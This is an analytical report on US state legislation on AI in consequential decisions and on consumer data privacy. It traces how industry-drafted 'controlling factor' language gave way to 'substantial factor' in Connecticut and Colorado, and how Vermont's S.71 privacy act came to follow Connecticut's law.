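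Three of the nine Workday-like bills came from Illinois and two from California. New York, Washington, Rhode Island and Oklahoma had one each. The Oklahoma bill, HB 3835, was new to the list. Connecticut's SB 2, the bill most closely tied to the working group, fell below the threshold. This does not contradict The Record, because the study used only the latest version of each bill, and SB 2 had changed a lot by then.

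It is also hard to say who copied whom. Three of the similar bills date from 2023, and Pham and colleagues did not know when Workday had shared its draft, so those bills could have influenced Workday instead. Rice and colleagues traced the phrase "controlling factor" to AB 331, a 2023 California bill that did not define it.

No Vermont bill reached the threshold, although the study placed nine in its category for consumer protection and regulation of AI systems. It gave one of them, Priestley's bill on "inherently dangerous" AI, as an example of that category. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.341* uses the phrase "controlling factor", but only to describe one of several ways a system can count as high-risk.

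The Communications Workers of America, a union, warns of "Workday Bills" in at least eleven states, including Vermont, in its guide *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026). The guide attributes the list to an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy & Technology. It gives no bill numbers, but the Vermont bill was most likely H.710, which shared SB 2's "controlling factor" definition. A test that looks for ten matching sentences could easily miss a bill that borrowed little more than a definition, even though the definition decides which tools the law covers.

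Still, the union uses the label loosely. Its guide lists Colorado among the states with Workday bills, but also recommends Colorado's 2024 act as an example of pro-worker legislation. No public record connects Priestley with Workday itself, and her later bill, H.340, dropped all three disputed features.

### From "controlling" to "substantial"

By then the leading bills no longer used Workday's test. The version of SB 2 that the Connecticut Senate passed in April 2024 covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, according to *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* by CBIA, the state's main business association. Colorado adopted the phrase and defined it broadly, to cover AI output that assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. California's bill had changed in the same way by July, as a table of definitions from the Future of Privacy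 Forum (2024) shows.

The law would have covered the retailer's software under Colorado's definition, because the ranking helped the manager choose and a different ranking could have put different people in the top twenty.

The change went against Workday's request and came within weeks of the advocates' criticism. But Colorado's act still let deployers assess their own systems and left enforcement to the attorney general, so the industry kept two of the three features. In their survey for FPF, Rice and colleagues found that companies thought "substantial factor" was unclear and civil rights groups thought it was too weak. Both sides had a chance to comment on the survey before FPF published it. The reviewers included two people from Workday, one from BSA, Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one from Consumer Reports, and Maroney.

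### What the speakers asked for in January 2025

At the working group's hearings on 27 January 2025, business groups complained of over-regulation and inconsistent rules, while labour and consumer advocates wanted tighter controls and a right to sue, according to Pluribus News' *Business, labor interests critique key AI bills*.

The Software & Information Industry Association's requests are the best documented on the business side. Its speaker, Bethany Abbate, called the high-risk framework "thoughtful" but asked for a narrower definition of "substantial factor" and for "algorithmic discrimination" to cover only measurable harm (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025). She wanted deployers, not developers, to be responsible for informing consumers. She also wanted limits on the attorney general's power to demand technical documents, and asked Connecticut to drop its rules on labelling AI-generated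 content.

Abbate liked that the Texas draft resembled Colorado's act, but she objected to the draft's exemption for high-risk systems under human oversight, which she said might create "unforeseen loopholes". Consumer groups had been making a similar complaint about the phrase "controlling factor" for a year.

Kara Williams of EPIC asked the lawmakers to prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, where Maroney's bill required only reasonable care to prevent it.

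A month later, Connecticut's legislature held its own hearing on Maroney's new version of SB 2. *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes* (Miller, 2025) reported that technology lobbyists and the administration of Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation now supported the bill, though its Hayley Tsukayama had criticised the Workday wording in 2024. Consumer Reports still wanted Maroney to close loopholes in the term "substantial factor". By then the bill had more support from consumer groups than from technology companies, even though it retained much of the design that BSA had proposed in 2021.

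Governor Lamont wanted instead to amend the state's unfair trade practices law to make clear that using AI is no defence to a claim of discrimination. Individuals could already sue under that law, so his approach, though lighter overall, would have given consumers a way to sue that Maroney's did not.

### What became of the bills

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it on 27 April 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Bias Audit Law With New Transparency Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, about six weeks before the act was due to start. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

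The replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also no longer requires risk-management programmes or annual impact assessments, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Companies must instead document their systems and tell people about them. Vendors may dislike one provision, which voids contract terms that would make somebody else pay for a company's discriminatory use of automated decisions. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

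Companies got a shorter list of duties in 2026, but Colorado did not return to Workday's test. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, which Fisher Phillips said means being a non-trivial factor that actually affects the outcome. The retailer's ranking would probably qualify, since it determined which applications the manager considered.

Virginia's 2024 bill used the "controlling factor" test, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The legislature passed a later version in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. Texas enacted Capriglione's bill in June 2025, after he removed most of the duties for private companies. The law forbids companies to use AI with the intent to discriminate, so an employer whose hiring software accidentally disadvantaged one group would not violate that rule.

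The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill again in 2025 after heavy amendment, but the House again declined to take it up because Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney then gave up on a single law for all consequential decisions. His 2026 bill, SB 5, combined rules on AI in employment and on companion chatbots with training programmes and support for AI companies. The change won over some former opponents. Paul Cicarella, a Republican senator, told CT Mirror that he was "definitely more supportive" than in earlier years, and the state's business association welcomed a "more targeted approach".

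The House passed SB 5 by 131 votes to 17 in the spring of 2026, and Lamont was expected to sign it, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. The bill would require employers to tell workers and job applicants when AI is a substantial factor in a decision about them. The retailer's 480 rejected applicants would learn about the software but not why it had ranked them so low, because Maroney, at the request of the governor's office, had removed a requirement to explain adverse decisions.

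SB 5 also included a pilot programme to test whether outside organisations could verify that companies comply with the state's AI and privacy laws. This was a small version of what the advocates had wanted in place of self-assessment. Technology trade groups still opposed the bill. One of them, NetChoice, told legislators in March that the bill would contribute to "an unsustainable patchwork of state laws".

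## Does Priestley accept Connecticut's law as the common standard?

Priestley accepts Connecticut's law as the common standard only in places. In May 2026 she rejected an industry lobbyist's argument that Vermont should match Connecticut's privacy law. But she cited that law's newer amendments to support her own position, and she offered to copy its wording for one definition. Two weeks later Vermont's legislature passed an act that follows Connecticut's law much more closely than the draft she had defended did.

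The privacy dispute bears on AI because the working group grew out of cooperation on privacy bills, and Maroney had led the work on Connecticut's 2022 privacy act. Other states copied that act so often that McDermott's *More than just maple syrup* (2026), a law firm's note, refers to bills drafted "in the Connecticut style". The act lets people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Connecticut's Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, had introduced a bill in 2020 that would have let individuals sue, but it met heavy lobbying, according to The Markup.

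### The 2024 bill and the governor's veto

Priestley's first privacy bill, H.121, passed the Vermont House unanimously in March 2024 (Lennett, *In the Trenches with State Policymakers Working to Pass Data Privacy Laws*, 2024). On 26 April her committee heard from five current and former lawmakers who had championed privacy bills in Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Montana and Oklahoma. All five described heavy lobbying and urged Vermont to pass a strong law. Many of their suggestions went further than they had managed in their own bills (EPIC, *State Lawmakers Testify about Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing*, 2024).

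Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky senator, said national groups, including the State Privacy and Security Coalition, worked through local chambers of commerce. Maggie O'Neil of Maine said L.L. Bean, the state's best-known retailer, had become a spokesman for the larger lobbying groups. Sara Love of Maryland said lobbyists started talking about small businesses only when they realised her bill was going to pass.

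Priestley described the hearing a month later in a Tech Policy Press article, *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill* (2024). She wrote that Vermont's legislators had refined their bill after learning from other states and decided to keep a private right of action. Around the same time, she told a reporter for Route Fifty's *'Death by a thousand cuts'* (2024), "I don't know how we fight this unless we're doing it together." So the cooperation she had in mind was mainly a defence against lobbyists active in many states. It did not require states to pass the same text, and in this case it encouraged Vermont to go further than the others.

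Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill that June. Nearly every industry in the state had opposed it, and Vermont lawmakers said they had never seen such a lobbying campaign, according to *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law* (2024), Politico's profile of the privacy lobbyist Andrew Kingman. Scott was the first governor to veto a comprehensive consumer privacy bill, and the legislature failed to override him, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

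The Senate tried again with a milder bill, S.71, which it passed by 29 votes to none in March 2025. The bill then stayed in Priestley's committee for more than a year. In June 2025 she said Vermont should hold out for the most protective law it could get, because strong privacy protection in the United States now depended on the states (Connecticut Public, 2025).

### The case for matching Connecticut

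By spring 2026 the committee was working on drafts much stricter than the Senate's bill. More than 100 Vermont businesses and professional associations objected in an open letter that the current draft went "beyond regional norms". The committee's Republican chair, Michael Marcotte, told Wells-Spackman of VTDigger that the letter "carries a lot of weight with the governor".

The Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Data Privacy* (2026) put the business case well. The Chamber said Vermont businesses wanted a privacy law that was "clear, fair, and possible to follow", and that they objected to "first-in-the-nation provisions that have not been tested anywhere else". It had in mind local shops, manufacturers and tourism businesses that use ordinary digital tools to find customers. If Vermont's law matched those of Connecticut and New Hampshire, a Vermont retailer selling in all three states could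 follow one set of procedures and look to the older laws to see what unclear terms meant in practice.

On 12 May a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition gave the committee a chart comparing draft 3.3, the committee's latest, with Connecticut's law. The coalition's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, but also Target, General Motors and Walgreens. The chart presented Connecticut's provisions as a "national consensus" and marked each place where Vermont's draft differed.

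The coalition objected that Draft 3.3 extended the definition of a processor (a company that handles data on another company's behalf) to subcontractors. It expected businesses to have to renegotiate existing contracts just for Vermont. It also pointed out that one of Connecticut's rules on deleting data was a 2023 compromise with consumer advocates, which other states had since copied without controversy. Changing that rule in Vermont would reopen a question that both sides had settled.

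### Priestley's reply

Priestley answered on 15 May, in her individual capacity, with *Response to National Industry Lobbyist Comparison Document* (2026). She said the coalition was using Connecticut's 2022 act as its benchmark and largely ignoring its 2025 amendments. She listed California, Maryland, Minnesota and Oregon as states with stronger provisions than the supposed baseline.

Her complaint about the benchmark was partly wrong. The chart's legend lists the 2025 amendments, and its summary of Connecticut's law uses the phrase "reasonably necessary and proportionate", which Connecticut added that year. She had a stronger case about 2026, because the chart omitted SB 4, which Connecticut's legislature had just passed. By her account, the bill banned the sale of precise location data and narrowed the exemption for publicly available information.

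Priestley also accused the coalition of waiting until the last moment so that nobody could rebut its document. That is a little unfair, because draft 3.3 was only four days old when the lobbyist submitted the comparison, though some of the disputed provisions may have been in earlier drafts. She said she was responding to 49 objections, but the chart has 48 numbered rows, and she gave no separate response to eleven of them. One of the eleven covered a requirement for independent review of companies' risk assessments for sensitive data, which the coalition said no other state's comprehensive privacy law contained.

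#### The location radius

Privacy laws usually give extra protection to data that shows a person's precise location. Connecticut's law covers data that places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, and Vermont's draft 3.3 used 1,850 feet. That increases the area by about 12 per cent, so the draft would have covered slightly less precise data. The coalition warned that app companies might have to treat holiday photographs and restaurant check-ins as sensitive.

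Priestley replied that California also uses 1,850 feet, and that Oregon's law, like the draft, covers past as well as present locations. As a compromise, she offered Oregon's definition, which has the 1,750-foot radius the coalition wanted but keeps the draft's broader coverage of past locations and the locations of devices linked to a person.

Those parts may matter more than the 100 feet. Suppose a data broker sells a record showing that a certain phone was near a clinic last March. Oregon's definition plainly covers the record. Connecticut's refers to data that "directly identifies the specific location of an individual", so the broker could argue that the record only locates a phone. The final act uses Connecticut's wording, though it uses 1,850 feet in a separate rule against tracking people around health care facilities.

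#### How much data a company may use

Connecticut lets a company collect data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purposes it has disclosed, and requires consent for a new purpose incompatible with them. This gives the company considerable control over its own limits. A recipe app could list selling users' shopping lists to data brokers among its purposes, and then collect the lists for that purpose unless a user opted out.

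Draft 3.3 applied the same test to everything a company did with the data, and set out factors for judging what a consumer would reasonably expect. For example, the attorney general could have asked whether people looking for recipes expected anybody to sell their shopping lists. Priestley said the committee had taken this standard from California after the coalition and the Chamber complained about earlier drafts. She said companies that already complied with California's law would therefore not need to change anything.

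That is a good answer to Amazon, but a weaker one to a Vermont shop that has never had to comply with California's law. Many such shops, however, would fall below the bill's general threshold of 35,000 consumers. The final act uses Connecticut's rule.

#### Sensitive data

The draft prohibited companies from processing sensitive data, such as health records or sexual orientation, unless doing so was "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer had requested. It banned the sale of such data outright. Connecticut allows both with the consumer's consent. The coalition argued that the draft took away people's choices, including the choice to share health data for research, and that "every other state" relied on consent.

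Priestley pointed out that Maryland had both rules and was already enforcing them. She also argued that consent means little when people must give it to use an app. Both points are good, but one state's rules do not establish a common standard, and she did not address the example of health research.

Vermont's final act requires consent for processing and for sale, including the sale of precise location data. On location sales, Vermont chose a weaker rule than the one Connecticut's legislature had just passed.

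#### Lawsuits

Draft 3.3 would have let consumers sue only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The coalition predicted class actions whose costs companies would pass on to consumers through higher prices, and said the threshold would penalise companies for growing. Priestley answered that companies of that size could afford to comply. She cited no other state's law on this point, although she cited such laws on most of the other major points.

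The final act has no private right of action. Its last sections, in the Vermont Legislature's *House Proposal of Amendment S.71* (2026), state that legislators intend to give the attorney general more money for enforcement and may consider letting consumers sue if that money is not provided. These statements do not bind a future legislature.

### What she was willing to copy

Priestley offered compromises on five definitions. Besides Oregon's wording on location, she suggested California's definition of processing, the definition of a processor from Vermont's 2025 children's privacy law, and Connecticut's 2025 definition of targeted advertising. She was also willing to stop treating philosophical beliefs as sensitive data. She offered no compromise on lawsuits, on the limits to data use or on the ban on selling sensitive data.

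Priestley looked for the best available wording in any state and treated a provision as reasonable if at least one state had already enacted it. This fairly answers the charge that Vermont was inventing untested rules, but it does not answer the argument for consistency. A bill that combined Maryland's rule on sensitive data, California's on data use and Oregon's on location might contain nothing new, but only a company operating in all three states would already be complying with all of it.

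### How closely the final act follows Connecticut

According to the Vermont Chamber of Commerce, the committee had started moving back towards the Senate's bill, with Connecticut's updates, before Priestley wrote her letter. It moved further after the letter. The table compares Connecticut's law, as described in the coalition's chart, with draft 3.3 and the final act on some of the other disputed points.

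| | Connecticut | Draft 3.3 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to delete data that a company got from somebody else | Company may delete it or stop most uses of it | Company must delete it | Same as Connecticut |
| What an agent may do for a consumer | Opt out only | Use all the consumer's rights | Same as Connecticut |
| Independent review of risk assessments for sensitive data | Not required | Required | Not required |
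| Attorney general's power to make rules | None | Yes | None, but must publish guidance |
| Nonprofits | Broad exemption | Exemption for certain kinds only | Exemption for certain kinds only |
| Conflict with another privacy law | Ordinary legal interpretation | More protective law applies | More protective law applies |

Vermont has now adopted Connecticut's rule on deletion requests, which Priestley had called "a massive loophole for data brokers". It also kept the draft's broader definition of a processor, even though she had offered to give that up.

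The House passed the bill 129 to 3 on 26 May 2026, and the Senate accepted the House's version three days later. Scott signed it on 16 June as Act 145, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. Marcotte said the bill gave businesses "a New England framework", according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Legislature passes data privacy bill, S.71* (2026).

Consumer advocates were disappointed. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports said the bill reflected "industry's favored model of legislation with no compromises on any of the key issues". His organisation and EPIC had urged legislators to vote against it, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, however, called the act one of the broadest in the country and said it closely resembled the 2025 version of Connecticut's law. Connecticut had strengthened its law considerably since 2022, so a close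 copy was broader than most state laws but still much weaker than the bill Scott had vetoed.

Vermont also took rules on automated decisions from Connecticut's 2025 amendments. If a company uses automated profiling to decide on a loan or a tenancy, for example, the person affected can question the result and learn the reason for it, where feasible. The company must also write an impact assessment. These rules overlap in purpose with Priestley's AI bill, H.340, but the act requires no independent audit and keeps the assessment confidential.

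Priestley has made no known public statement about the final act. She presented it to the House on the committee's behalf, according to BillSponsor's *Vermont Senate Bill 71*, and was not among the nine members who tried unsuccessfully to amend it on the floor. Presenting a committee's bill is routine, so this shows she was willing to help the compromise pass, but not that she had changed her mind about Connecticut's law.
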